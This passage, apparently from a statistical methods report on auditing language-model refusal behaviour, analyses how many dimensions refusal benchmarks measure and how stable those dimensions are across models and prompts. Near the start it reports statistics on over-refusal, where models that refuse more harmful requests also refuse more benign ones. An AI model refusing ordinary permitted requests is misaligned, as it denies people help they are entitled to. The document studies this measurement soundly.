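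The first factor shows the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both lists of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), where models score well by answering benign requests. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more benign ones, but the correlations are too weak for an auditor to infer one rate from the other.

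The other two factors have less evidence behind them, since each rests mainly on two benchmarks. The truthfulness factor was nearly uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), while the contextual harm factor correlated with it at 0.65. Oddly, Do-Not-Answer, a list of harmful requests, is grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. AdvBench, a set of direct requests for harm, is also oddly grouped with a benchmark about health.

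The grouping may also reflect how the replies were graded. All the benchmarks in the first group used language models as graders, and only AdvBench and Health-ORSC relied on fixed phrases. A model that refuses in unusual words would score low on both, however often it refused. Grading all eight sets of replies with the same kind of grader would show how much of the grouping comes from the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings and don't claim to have validated them.

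### Choosing the number of dimensions

Adding a dimension always improves the fit to the data in hand, so the analyst needs a rule for stopping. Parallel analysis provides one by comparing the real table with random ones. The analyst generates many tables of the same size with no relation between the columns, extracts components from each and records the eigenvalues. The analyst keeps the first real component if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. The second is tested the same way against the second eigenvalues, and so on until one fails.

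Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. RMSEA measures the remaining misfit, and analysts usually look for a value below 0.06. CFI measures the improvement over a model in which nothing correlates, and they usually look for a value above 0.95. AIC and BIC weigh the likelihood of the data against the number of parameters, and BIC usually penalises extra parameters more heavily.

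To test prediction with held-out likelihood, the analyst fits the model to part of the data and calculates how probable the fitted model makes the rest. An extra dimension that only describes noise should make these predictions worse or leave them unchanged.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied all of these rules, some to the table of eight abilities and some to a second analysis that fitted up to four dimensions directly to 5,055 individual prompts.

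| Criterion | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | Eight abilities | 3 dimensions |
| Parallel analysis, factor version | Eight abilities | 3 |
| Parallel analysis, component version | Eight abilities | 2 |
| BIC | Individual prompts | 2 |
| RMSEA | Eight abilities | No solution passes |
| AIC | Individual prompts | Still improving at 4 |
| Held-out likelihood | Individual prompts | Large gains up to 3, a small one at 4 |
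| Parallel analysis by shuffling | Individual prompts | At most 22 |

They ran the held-out test by fitting the prompts' parameters on four fifths of the models and predicting the responses of the remaining fifth. Dividing the published log-likelihoods by the number of responses gives the typical probability that the fitted model assigned to the observed response. It was 66.0% with one dimension, 67.4% with two, 68.1% with three and 68.4% with four. The second dimension raised this probability about twice as much as the third did, and the fourth added little.

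The bound of 22 comes from shuffling responses to break any relation between prompts, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that this method counts too many dimensions when there are far fewer models than prompts. Near-duplicate prompts could also raise the count, because responses to ten wordings of one request vary together. This would be a real pattern in the table, but it would be little help in understanding how models differ in general.

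They chose three factors but regard only the need for at least two as robust. Safety data need more factors than published data on ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used capability benchmarks, and parallel analysis supported a single factor that explained 75% of the variance.

A large first component is not enough to establish a dimension. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an analysis of 18 models on several benchmarks, the first component accounted for 48.7% of the variance. With the models' ranks instead of their scores, the share fell to 40.8% and parallel analysis retained no factor. Both shares passed the study's 40% rule of thumb, but the study concluded that it could not infer a common safety factor. Takayama and Shimizu report the share along with the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the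 second and the typical gap between the observed correlations and those a single factor implies. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the ratio was 12.7 and the gap 0.07 for high school psychology, compared with 1.7 and 0.19 for abstract algebra. A single score therefore summarises the psychology questions much better than the algebra questions.

### One dimension is not enough

A prompt-by-prompt analysis of one benchmark also supports the case against a single dimension. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by a Stanford research centre. They hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted item response models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, and they did this for five random splits. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability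 given to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Item response model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, equal discrimination for all prompts | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, 2PL plus a minimum pass rate for each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions, no groups specified | about 0.28 | 75% |
| Three dimensions: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |
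| Seven dimensions: HarmBench's harm categories | 0.255 | 77% |

The contrast between 0.470 and 0.28 overstates the case for using more dimensions. The 2PL includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The published figures imply that it fitted them much worse, which points to a problem with the fitting. A fairer comparison is the best one-dimensional model, at 0.322, against the three-dimensional one, at 0.258. The three-dimensional model did better in all five splits from every random starting point.

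The number of dimensions is much less clear, since any number from two to ten predicted about equally well when the analysis was free to form its own groups. Stewart and colleagues also compared the eigenvalues with those of random yes-or-no tables and found that several exceeded the random cutoff. This comparison is weaker evidence than the predictions, because one trait can produce several large eigenvalues when prompts differ in how often models pass them.

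Much of the separation between dimensions came from the copyright prompts. Scores on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. Without the copyright prompts, separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than a single dimension in every split, but they reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. This raised the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome by about one percentage point.

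This analysis and the one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are not fully independent, because both include HarmBench and some of the same models. Although they use different graders, fitting methods and ways of holding out data, a single dimension gave the worst predictions in both. An auditor with similar data should therefore report copyright separately from other harmful requests, and treat any finer division as provisional until it reappears with other models and prompts.

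## How many models and prompts make the dimensions stable

A dimension is stable if another sample of models and prompts would give nearly the same one. Most published advice on sample size comes from psychology, where a typical study puts a few dozen questions to several hundred people. Refusal data usually have fewer respondents (models) than questions (prompts), so that advice doesn't directly apply. BioTIER has 52 models and 542 prompts, and Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 models and 398 prompts.

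### Models are the sample

In an audit, models correspond to the people answering a questionnaire, and prompts correspond to the questions. A prompt's loading depends on its correlations with other prompts, each computed across the same set of models. For independent models, the standard error of a correlation r is roughly (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. With 52 models and a true correlation of 0.3, this is 0.13, so the 95% margin is about 0.25. Adding another 500 prompts would not reduce that margin, because the new correlations would be just as uncertain.

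More prompts do improve each model's score. Suppose every prompt has a correlation of a with a trait such as caution, and the rest of its variation is unrelated to the other prompts. The average of p prompts then has a correlation with the trait of

√[pa²/(1 + (p − 1)a²)]

With a = 0.4, this is 0.81 for 10 prompts, 0.95 for 50 and 0.995 for 500, however many models the auditor tests.

That average gives every prompt the same weight, whereas principal component analysis estimates the weights from the few models available. Hellton and Thoresen (2014), in *Asymptotic distribution of principal component scores for pervasive, high-dimensional eigenvectors*, showed that the scores can still be informative when the weights are inaccurate. They kept the number of respondents fixed and let the number of variables grow. They assumed that each component affected a constant share of the variables, so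 that its eigenvalue grew in proportion to their number. Under these conditions, the estimated weights never converge to the true ones. But if there is one component, each respondent's estimated score converges to the true score multiplied by a constant that is the same for everyone, so the ranking is right. If there are several, the estimated scores converge to a rescaled and rotated version of the true ones.

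An auditor with 52 models and 542 prompts may therefore know quite well how those models compare with one another, but only roughly which dimension each prompt measures. Adding prompts makes the scores on a dimension more reliable only if the new prompts reflect that dimension. Five hundred more requests for song lyrics would help with the scores for copyright caution but not with those for malware.

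### Rules of thumb and the simulations that displaced them

Psychologists long relied on simple rules for sample size. *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 1999) lists textbook minimums of 100, 200 and 250 respondents, and a scale on which 100 is poor, 300 good and 1,000 excellent. Other textbooks set minimums ranging from 3 to 10 respondents per variable. With models as respondents and 542 prompts as variables, that would mean 1,626 to 5,420 models, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested at most 192.

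There was little evidence for these rules. In *The Relationship of Sample Size to the Stability of Component Patterns*, Guadagnoli (1984) tested them by drawing samples from artificial populations with known loadings and checking how closely the sample loadings matched. Here, a loading is the correlation between a variable and a component, not a weight as in the last section's worked example.

| Loading in the population | Respondents needed for a good match |
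|---|---|
| 0.8 | every sample size tried was enough |
| 0.6 | at least 150 |
| 0.4, with few variables per component | 300 to 400 |

Guadagnoli and Velicer (1988) tested 36 to 144 variables, 3 to 18 components and 50 to 1,000 respondents. They concluded that the size of the loadings and the absolute number of respondents mattered most, and that the ratio of respondents to variables was not important.

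Osborne and Costello (2004), in *Sample size and subject to item ratio in principal components analysis*, reanalysed Guadagnoli and Velicer's published results and disagreed with them about the ratio of respondents to variables. With the other conditions held constant, a higher ratio improved the match and raised the odds of assigning every variable to the right component, while the number of respondents had a separate effect only on how often the analysis missed a real loading. The ratio mattered less as the number of respondents grew. Guadagnoli and Velicer had discarded and redrawn simulated samples whose pattern was too blurred to match to the true components. With loadings of 0.4, they did this in 15 of the 45 designs with fewer than five respondents per variable, in 1 of the 15 with five to ten, and in none of the 9 with more.

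Both analyses are only partly relevant to refusal data. Guadagnoli and Velicer left out or altered the designs with fewer respondents than variables, so the lowest ratio of respondents to variables in their results was 1.04, whereas BioTIER's is about 0.1. The simulated patterns were also unrealistically simple, since every variable loaded on one component and had zero loadings on the rest.

MacCallum and colleagues explain why no single minimum sample size suits every factor analysis. Factor analysis assumes that the parts of the variables that the factors don't explain are uncorrelated with one another. This may be true in the population, but in any sample those parts correlate by chance, and the analysis attributes some of that correlation to common factors. The resulting error is small when the unexplained parts are small. A variable's communality is the share of its variance that the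 common factors explain. For a variable that loads on one factor, communality is the loading squared, so loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give communalities of 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16.

They tested this with 3,600 simulated samples. The populations had 20 variables and three factors, 20 variables and seven factors, or 10 variables and three factors. Communalities were high (0.6 to 0.8), low (0.2 to 0.4) or spread from 0.2 to 0.8, and samples had 60, 100, 200 or 400 respondents. They measured success by the cosine of the angle between the sample factor and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect match. They regard 0.92 or more as good and anything below 0.82 as poor. Communality accounted for 41% of the variation in this measure, sample size for 15%, and the numbers of variables and factors for 11%.

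| Communalities | Factors | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| All above about 0.6 | Well determined | Can be well below 100 |
| Around 0.5 | Well determined | 100 to 200 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few, with six or seven variables each | Well over 100 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few, with three or four variables each | At least 300 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Many, each weakly determined | Well over 500 |

Individual prompts probably belong near the bottom of this table. MacCallum and colleagues warn against analysing large, varied collections of test questions because single questions tend to have low communalities, and a yes-or-no refusal is about the coarsest score a single prompt can have.

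Averaging groups of prompts before the analysis can reduce the number of models needed. By the formula for scores, the average of 20 prompts that each load at 0.4 on the same trait has a communality of about 0.79. An auditor could turn 540 prompts into 27 such averages, for which 60 to 100 models might be enough. With averaging, more prompts do help the loadings, because they make each group's average more reliable. But the auditor has to choose the groups beforehand, and the analysis can't find any dimension that separates prompts within the same group.

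Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did something similar when they analysed eight benchmark abilities instead of 5,067 prompts. Their three factors explained 77% of the variance, so the average communality was about 0.77. At that level, 134 models is a reasonable number for the refusal factor, which rests on four benchmarks. The other two factors rest mainly on two benchmarks each, fewer than the three or four high-loading variables that MacCallum and colleagues consider the minimum for a well-determined factor.

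### Loadings near a cutoff

Even a very large sample may not settle whether a prompt belongs to a dimension. Hirschfeld, von Brachel and Thielsch (2014), in *Selecting items for Big Five questionnaires*, analysed the answers of 10,285 people to a personality questionnaire with 44 questions. They used a common rule, keeping a question if its loading was above 0.3 on its own factor and on no other. In resamples of 1,000 people, the decision was inconsistent for eight questions, meaning that each was neither kept nor dropped in more than 90% of the resamples. For three questions, it was still inconsistent with resamples as large as the full group.

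The cutoff causes much of this instability. One question had a loading of 0.296 on a second factor, so a tiny change could push it over the cutoff. When Hirschfeld and colleagues added people one at a time in random order, the decision on that question typically settled after about 7,800 people. For an audit, it is safer to report each prompt's loading with its uncertainty than to sort prompts into those that measure a dimension and those that don't.

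### Why close eigenvalues make components mix

Low communality isn't the only cause of instability. A component can also be unstable because another component captures nearly as much variance. For normally distributed data with many more models than prompts, the expected squared sine of the angle between estimated component k and the true one is approximately

(λ_k/n) × Σ_{j≠k} λ_j/(λ_k − λ_j)²

where λ_k is the component's eigenvalue. Each term in the sum describes how far component k leans towards component j, and it grows rapidly as the two eigenvalues approach each other.

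Suppose there are ten prompts and 500 models, and that two components have eigenvalues of 3.0 and 2.6 while the other eight have 0.55 each. The estimated first component is typically rotated about 18° towards the second, but only about 4° towards the other eight combined. The second is similarly rotated towards the first, so both turn within a shared plane that hardly moves.

If the two eigenvalues were equal, any two perpendicular directions in that plane would capture the same variance, and the pair the analysis returned would depend on chance. One sample of models might give a malware component and a copyright component, while another might give a general tendency to refuse and a contrast between malware and copyright. The loadings would differ, but a map of the models would have the same shape in both cases, rotated by 45°. An analyst comparing two samples should therefore compare the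 planes, or rotate one set of components to match the other before comparing loadings.

The Davis-Kahan theorem gives a limit on the error without assuming normal data. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle θ between the estimated and true component satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2E/min(λ_{k−1} − λ_k, λ_k − λ_{k+1})

where E is the largest error, in any direction, in the estimated variances. The denominator is the gap to the nearest eigenvalue. For two components taken together, the limit is 2√2 × E divided by the gap between that pair and the rest.

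Suppose E is 0.3 in the example, which is plausible with 500 models. For the first component alone, the limit on the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is 2 × 0.3/0.4 = 1.5, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane, the limit is 0.85/2.05, or 0.41, so the estimated plane lies within about 25° of the true one. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller.

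Simulations by Bispo and Marques (2022), in *Stability of principal components under normal and non-normal parent populations*, show that a larger sample may not stabilize a component when no gap separates its eigenvalue from the next. They drew 5,000 samples for each of many combinations of 3 to 25 variables and 30 to 500 observations, and called a component stable if its cosine with the true one was at least 0.95. In one set of populations, every pair of variables had the same correlation, which produces one large eigenvalue and makes the rest smaller and equal. The first component was usually stable, but the second almost never was, even with 500 observations. If models differed only in general caution and all prompts measured it equally well, a second component would be unstable for the same reason, and any name an analyst gave it would describe noise.

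Bispo and Marques also tested a warning sign that an analyst can calculate from the data:

ℓ_k√(2/n)/(ℓ_k − ℓ_{k+1})

where ℓ_k is the observed eigenvalue. The numerator is the approximate standard error of the eigenvalue and the denominator is the gap to the next one, so a ratio above 1 means that sampling error could account for the whole gap. For BioTIER, whose first two components captured 61% and 10% of the variance, the ratio is 0.23 for the first. For the second, it would be below 1 only if the third component captured less than about 8%.

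The ratio worked well for first components, particularly with many variables. It failed for the second component in the populations with equal correlations, probably because sampling error spreads the observed eigenvalues apart even when the true ones are equal. *Assessing the Stability of Principal Components Using Regression* (Sinha and Buchanan, 1995) offers an older alternative, a regression that predicts the average cosine between the sample component and the true one. Sinha and Buchanan fitted it to simulated normal data, and it also predicted well for three non-normal distributions.

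### More prompts than models

When there are more prompts than models, noise can make a weak component disappear entirely, not just blur it. Each prompt adds its own noise, and *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009) points out that this noise doesn't average out when there are too many variables for the sample.

Statisticians usually study this with a spiked model, in which one direction has variance λ and every other direction has variance 1, the noise. They let the number of prompts p and the number of models n grow together at a fixed ratio γ = p/n. If λ is at most

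1 + √γ

the estimated component contains no information about the true one. *Sparse PCA* (2024) describes the two as asymptotically orthogonal, which means that the angle between them approaches 90°. Above the threshold, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limits

cos²θ = [1 − γ/(λ − 1)²]/[1 + γ/(λ − 1)]

observed eigenvalue = λ × [1 + γ/(λ − 1)]

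For 542 prompts and 52 models, γ is 10.4 and the threshold is 4.23.

| True eigenvalue | Observed eigenvalue | Cosine with the true component |
|---|---|---|
| 4.23 or less | 17.9 | 0 |
| 11 | 22.5 | 0.66 |
| 31 | 41.8 | 0.86 |
| 101 | 111.5 | 0.95 |

The observed eigenvalue is always too high, and the error is worst for weak components. With pure noise, the first observed eigenvalue is about 18, although every true eigenvalue is 1. An analyst who kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1, as some textbooks advise, would therefore keep dozens of meaningless components.

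With loadings of 0.4, a component that affects about 50 of the 542 prompts has an eigenvalue of about 11, and one that affects nearly all of them has an eigenvalue of about 101. A table of this size can therefore give a clear estimate of a general tendency to refuse but a poor estimate of a trait specific to one kind of request. When the cosine between the estimated and true components is 0.66, they are 49° apart, and noise accounts for more than half of the estimated component's total squared weight.

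The threshold is sharp only for infinitely large tables. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) notes that with fixed numbers of prompts and models, the probability of losing the component rises as the noise increases. A component with an eigenvalue of 5 might appear weakly in one sample of 52 models and be absent from the next.

The formulas also help to explain why Guadagnoli and Velicer found that the number of variables mattered so little. Suppose a share f of the prompts load at a on the component, and the noise is the same in all of them. The eigenvalue is then 1 + pfs, where s = a²/(1 − a²). For a large number of prompts, substituting this into the formula for the cosine gives

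cos²θ ≈ nfs/(1 + nfs)

A component's stability depends on the number of models, the strength of the loadings and the share of prompts affected. It does not depend on the total number of prompts, because extra prompts add noise but also strengthen the component, and the two effects cancel.

| Loading | Models for a cosine of 0.95 if all prompts load | If one prompt in five loads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 27 |
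| 0.6 | 17 | 83 |
| 0.4 | 49 | 243 |

The formula gives a cosine of about 0.98 with 50 respondents at a loading of 0.8, 150 at 0.6, or 400 at 0.4, assuming three equally strong components that each affect a third of the variables. These sample sizes are close to those in Guadagnoli's results, although he measured a good match differently. The agreement suggests that the absolute number of models is still what to plan for when prompts outnumber models, provided the added prompts keep measuring the same traits.

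Prompts that don't measure the trait make the estimate worse. If the component with an eigenvalue of 11 affects 50 prompts and the auditor removes 342 of the others, leaving 200, its cosine rises from 0.66 to 0.83. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* recommends selecting a small subset of the variables before the analysis for this reason. An auditor could analyse each harm category separately, which also avoids choosing prompts by looking at the results. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* (Goldberg and Kercheval, 2023) offers a correction that reduces one kind of bias in the first component when variables far outnumber observations, but it can't make up for having too few models.

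By these formulas, BioTIER's first two components look stable. Their cosines would be above 0.99 and about 0.97, respectively, if everything beyond them were equal noise and the models were independent.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and lopsided prompts

This theory doesn't describe a column of ones and zeros very well. If only one of 52 models refuses a prompt, that model determines all the prompt's correlations. Two such prompts have a correlation of 1 if the same model refused both, and −0.02 if different models refused them. A single unusual model can therefore create a block of perfectly correlated prompts, which may appear as a dimension in the analysis.

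Prompts that all but a handful of models treat alike do more damage if the analyst standardises the columns, that is, rescales them to the same variance. Without rescaling, a prompt that one model in 52 refuses has about one thirteenth of the variance of a prompt that half refuse, so it has little influence. Rescaling gives both the same influence. An analyst who wants to standardise should first drop the near-unanimous prompts.

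Factor analysts usually handle yes-or-no data by estimating the correlation between the hidden tendencies behind the answers. This removes the distortion but requires more models for the same precision. When two prompts are unrelated and half the models refuse each, the variance of the estimate is about 2.5 times what it would be if the auditor could observe the tendencies directly, so 52 models give as much precision as 21 would with direct observation. If only a tenth of the models refuse each prompt, the variance is 8.5 times what it would be with direct observation, and 52 models give as much precision as about six. Averaging several runs of each prompt recovers some of the lost information.

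Departures from normality matter less when the outcomes are continuous. Bispo and Marques repeated their simulations with skewed and heavy-tailed data and found stable components somewhat less often, mainly when there were few variables. The pattern of correlations mattered much more. But they used at least 30 observations and at most 25 variables, so they never tested more variables than observations. They also did not test yes-or-no outcomes.

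### Models from the same developer

In the formulas, every model counts as an independent respondent, but a table of 52 models may contain several versions of the same product, or several models that one developer trained on the same safety data. Geneticists have the same problem with people who share ancestry. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* shows that the analysis will find K − 1 real components that only separate groups if the sample consists of K distinct groups whose members resemble one another and there are enough variables. BioTIER's models come from ten developers, so up to nine components could reflect who made each model.

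Such components are real features of the table. More prompts make them clearer but don't show whether they are dimensions of refusal in general. If each developer's models follow a common policy on conceptual biology questions, the contrast that Marshall and colleagues found between Anthropic's models and recent ones from OpenAI and Google may reflect only three companies' decisions, however many models each has released. It might not appear in a sample of other developers' models. An analyst can test this by leaving out one developer at a time.

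A quirk shared by one developer's models, such as refusing every prompt that names a particular pathogen, is more harmful than shared caution because it links prompts that other developers' models treat as unrelated. If a developer's models are all cautious but otherwise answer like other developers' models, they still provide separate evidence about which prompts measure caution, though they cover only a narrow range of it.

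The design effect for related prompts can also be used to estimate the loss from having several models per developer. With 5.2 models per developer and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.1, so 52 models are worth about 17 independent ones. For 542 prompts, this raises the detection threshold from 4.23 to about 6.6. The cosine falls from 0.66 to 0.40 for a component with an eigenvalue of 11, and from 0.95 to 0.87 for one with an eigenvalue of 101. These figures are only a rough guide, because the design effect applies to averages rather than loadings.

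An auditor who can add models should therefore look for new developers before adding more versions from the same ones. At the same correlation, 52 models from 26 developers would provide as much information as about 35 independent models, twice as many as 52 models from ten developers.

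## Testing stability by subsampling

The sample-size formulas for components assume that models are independent and noise is evenly spread, but real tables seldom meet either assumption. An analyst should therefore also test stability directly by repeating the analysis on parts of the table and measuring how well the results agree. This test needs no new replies, but some versions of it show close agreement even for a dimension that would not appear in another sample.

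### The procedure

1. Choose what to resample: single prompts, single models, or whole groups such as templates and developers.
2. Draw two subsets that share no members. Repeat this at least 100 times at each of several sizes, up to half the table.
3. Refit the whole analysis on each subset, including every step that used the data, such as dropping near-unanimous prompts or choosing the number of dimensions.
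4. Match the components. Their signs are arbitrary, and two components with similar eigenvalues can swap places, so pair each component with its closest counterpart and reverse signs where necessary.
5. Calculate the agreement for each matched pair.
6. Plot the median agreement and the lowest 5% of results against the size of the subsets.

The choice in step 1 determines what the test can show.

| Resample | Compare | The test shows whether the result would hold for |
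|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Models' scores | other wordings from the same templates |
| Whole templates | Models' scores | other templates |
| Models | Prompts' loadings | other models from the same developers |
| Whole developers | Prompts' loadings | other developers' models |

Some tables have so few groups that the analyst can try every split. BioTIER's ten developers, for example, divide into two sets of five in only 126 ways.

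Refitting on half the models also removes information about rarely refused prompts. If 3 of 52 models refuse a prompt, there is a 24% chance that all three fall in the same half, leaving no variation on that prompt in the other half. The analyst should compare loadings only for prompts that vary in both halves, and report how many prompts this excludes.

Collecting a second set of replies to the same prompts shows how much of the instability comes from sampling and grading. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies from the same model endpoints more than once, the graded outcome changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts in Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier grades the replies, and on 25% in TruthfulQA, where the label depends on whether a similarity score passes a threshold. Loadings on TruthfulQA prompts could therefore shift between two collections even if the models stayed the same.

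### Measuring agreement

The usual measure for a single component is the congruence coefficient, which psychologists associate with Ledyard Tucker. For loadings x_j in one subset and y_j in the other, it is

φ = Σ x_j y_j / √(Σ x_j² × Σ y_j²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of loadings. It equals 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular.

By a common convention, two factors count as effectively equal at 0.95 or more and fairly similar at 0.85 to 0.94. Urbano Lorenzo-Seva and Jos ten Berge proposed these cutoffs in 2006, after asking experienced factor analysts to judge how alike pairs of factors looked. The cutoffs are therefore based on expert judgment and do not correspond to any error rate.

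Congruence can also be low because two components with close eigenvalues have mixed with each other, even though the plane they span barely moves, as described in the previous section. In an invented example, an analyst extracts two components from each half of the models.

| | Malware 1 | Malware 2 | Lyrics 1 | Lyrics 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, component 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
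| First half, component 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second half, component 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half, component 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The congruence is 0.71 for the first components and 0.62 for the second after a change of sign. Both values are poor, but they don't show whether the plane spanned by the two components has moved.

Principal angles compare the planes directly. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between the directions in each plane that are perpendicular to the first pair. To calculate them, the analyst puts each half's loadings in a matrix, A or B, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles. Here the singular values are 1 and 0.88, so the angles are 0° and 29°. The planes share the malware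 direction but differ somewhat on lyrics.

Procrustes alignment rotates one set of components, with a reflection if necessary, to match the other as closely as possible. If the singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is UVᵀ. In the example, this rotation turns the first half's components into one for malware and one for lyrics, and their congruences with the second half become 1.00 and 0.88. An analyst who wants to interpret individual components should report the values before and after alignment. The low values before alignment show that the names given to the components in either half are unreliable, even though the two dimensions together are fairly stable.

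### Reading a split-half result

Each half contains only half the models, so its components are noisier than those from the full table. If r is the average congruence between separate halves and their errors are independent, the squared cosine between the full-table component and the true one is approximately

2r/(1 + r)

Psychologists use the same formula to predict how reliable a test would be if it were twice as long. A congruence of 0.82 between halves corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 for the full table, so applying the 0.95 cutoff to the halves would be too strict.

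The next table shows the results of the previous section's formulas for 52 independent models and many prompts that each have a loading of 0.4.

| Comparison | Expected congruence |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups of 13 models | 0.71 |
| Two separate halves of 26 models | 0.83 |
| Two random subsets of 42 models, which share about 34 | 0.98 |
| The full table and the true component | 0.95 |

The overlapping subsets agree better with each other than the full table agrees with the truth, because they share most of their models and therefore most of their errors. An analyst who repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models would see agreement of 0.98 and could easily conclude that the component was almost exact. Agreement also always approaches 1 as the subsets approach the size of the full table, so a curve that flattens there is not evidence that the analysis has enough models.

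Overlapping subsets can also be used to estimate the standard error of a single loading, with a correction. If each subset has m of the N models, the variance of the full-table estimate is approximately m/(N − m) times the variance of the subset estimates around the full-table estimate. With four fifths of the models in each subset, the factor is 4, so the uncorrected standard error would be half the correct value. With half the models, the factor is 1 and no correction is needed.

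### Agreement that means little

Congruence can be high just because all the loadings have the same sign. Suppose the loadings in each half have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but a prompt's loading in one half is unrelated to its loading in the other. The expected congruence is still 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.1²), or 0.94. Both halves show a general tendency to refuse, but the loadings from one half don't help predict which prompts measure it best in the other. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of loadings would be about zero, so it is worth reporting beside the congruence.

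Alignment makes even unrelated solutions look somewhat alike, because it picks the rotation that brings them closest together. Two unrelated directions among eight benchmarks have a typical (root mean square) cosine of √(1/8), or 0.35. For two unrelated three-dimensional subspaces, the typical cosine of the principal angles is √(3/8), or 0.61. With 542 prompts instead of eight benchmarks, it is only 0.07. An analysis of a few benchmarks therefore needs a baseline for chance agreement. To get one, the analyst can shuffle each column of the table separately, which breaks the relations between columns, and then rerun the whole procedure, including the matching and alignment.

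Subsampling without replacement avoids the duplicates that bootstrapping introduces. Drawing 52 models with replacement gives about 33 different ones, and one of them will often appear four times. Its quirks then count four times, and in a table with more prompts than models they can form a component of their own. With 542 prompts of pure noise, four copies of one model produce an eigenvalue of around 40, compared with about 18 for the largest eigenvalue in the original table. Duplicated prompts cause a similar problem, because two copies correlate perfectly and look like a small dimension.

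Agreement between subsamples can be most misleading when the prompts are resampled but the models stay the same. If 542 prompts each have a loading of 0.4 on a trait, average scores from two random halves of the prompts will correlate at about 0.98 across models. The correlation would be the same with five models as with 52, and a dimension found only in one developer's models would reappear in every half of the prompts. This test shows that the scores are precise for the models in the table, but not that the dimension would matter among other models.

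### The most discriminating prompts in another half of the models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a split-half test to check the discrimination parameters in their item response models. They randomly split the tested models in half and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They then took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and calculated how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging the results over ten splits.

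| Benchmark | Retained without priors | Retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Most of this loss comes from selecting on noise. A prompt can reach the top 25 because it separates cautious models from permissive ones, or because its estimate happened to be too high in that half. Choosing the highest estimates favors prompts with large upward errors, and those errors don't recur in the other half.

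A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 500 prompts have true discriminations with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimation error in each half has a standard deviation of 1.5. The 25 prompts with the highest estimates in the first half will average about 4.8 there but only about 1.8 in the second half, or 38% as much, even though the prompts haven't changed. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the two averages would be 3.0 and 2.2, and the second would be 75% of the first.

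Halving the group of models also produces more of the runaway estimates mentioned earlier, which occur when a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly. The priors that limit these estimates are log-normal for the prompt's discrimination and normal for its intercept, which reflects how often models pass the prompt.

The improvement in retention is partly automatic. A prior strong enough to give every prompt the same discrimination would produce 100% retention and no information about which prompts are best. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, which suggests the priors mainly affected extreme values. Reporting how many of the top 25 prompts in one half are also in the top 25 in the other would test the selection more directly, because shrinking all estimates by the same proportion would not change that number.

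The halves were also not fully independent. The 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI, so a random split puts closely related models in both halves. Splitting the models by developer would probably show lower retention, with or without the priors.

### Directions inside a single model

Some researchers look for refusal dimensions inside one model instead of across many. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers often define a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on benign prompts from the average on harmful prompts. Here the model is fixed and the prompts are the sample, so using more prompts makes the estimated direction more precise.

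Let D be the length of the true difference between the two averages, and let T_h and T_b be the total variances of the activations on harmful and benign prompts, summed over all coordinates. With n independent prompts of each kind, the expected squared error of the estimated difference is

(T_h + T_b)/n

If the error is spread over many coordinates, the cosine between two directions from separate sets of prompts is approximately

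D²/[D² + (T_h + T_b)/n]

Suppose this cosine is 0.94 with 11 prompts of each kind. Four times as many prompts would cut the squared error to a quarter and raise the cosine to about 0.98.

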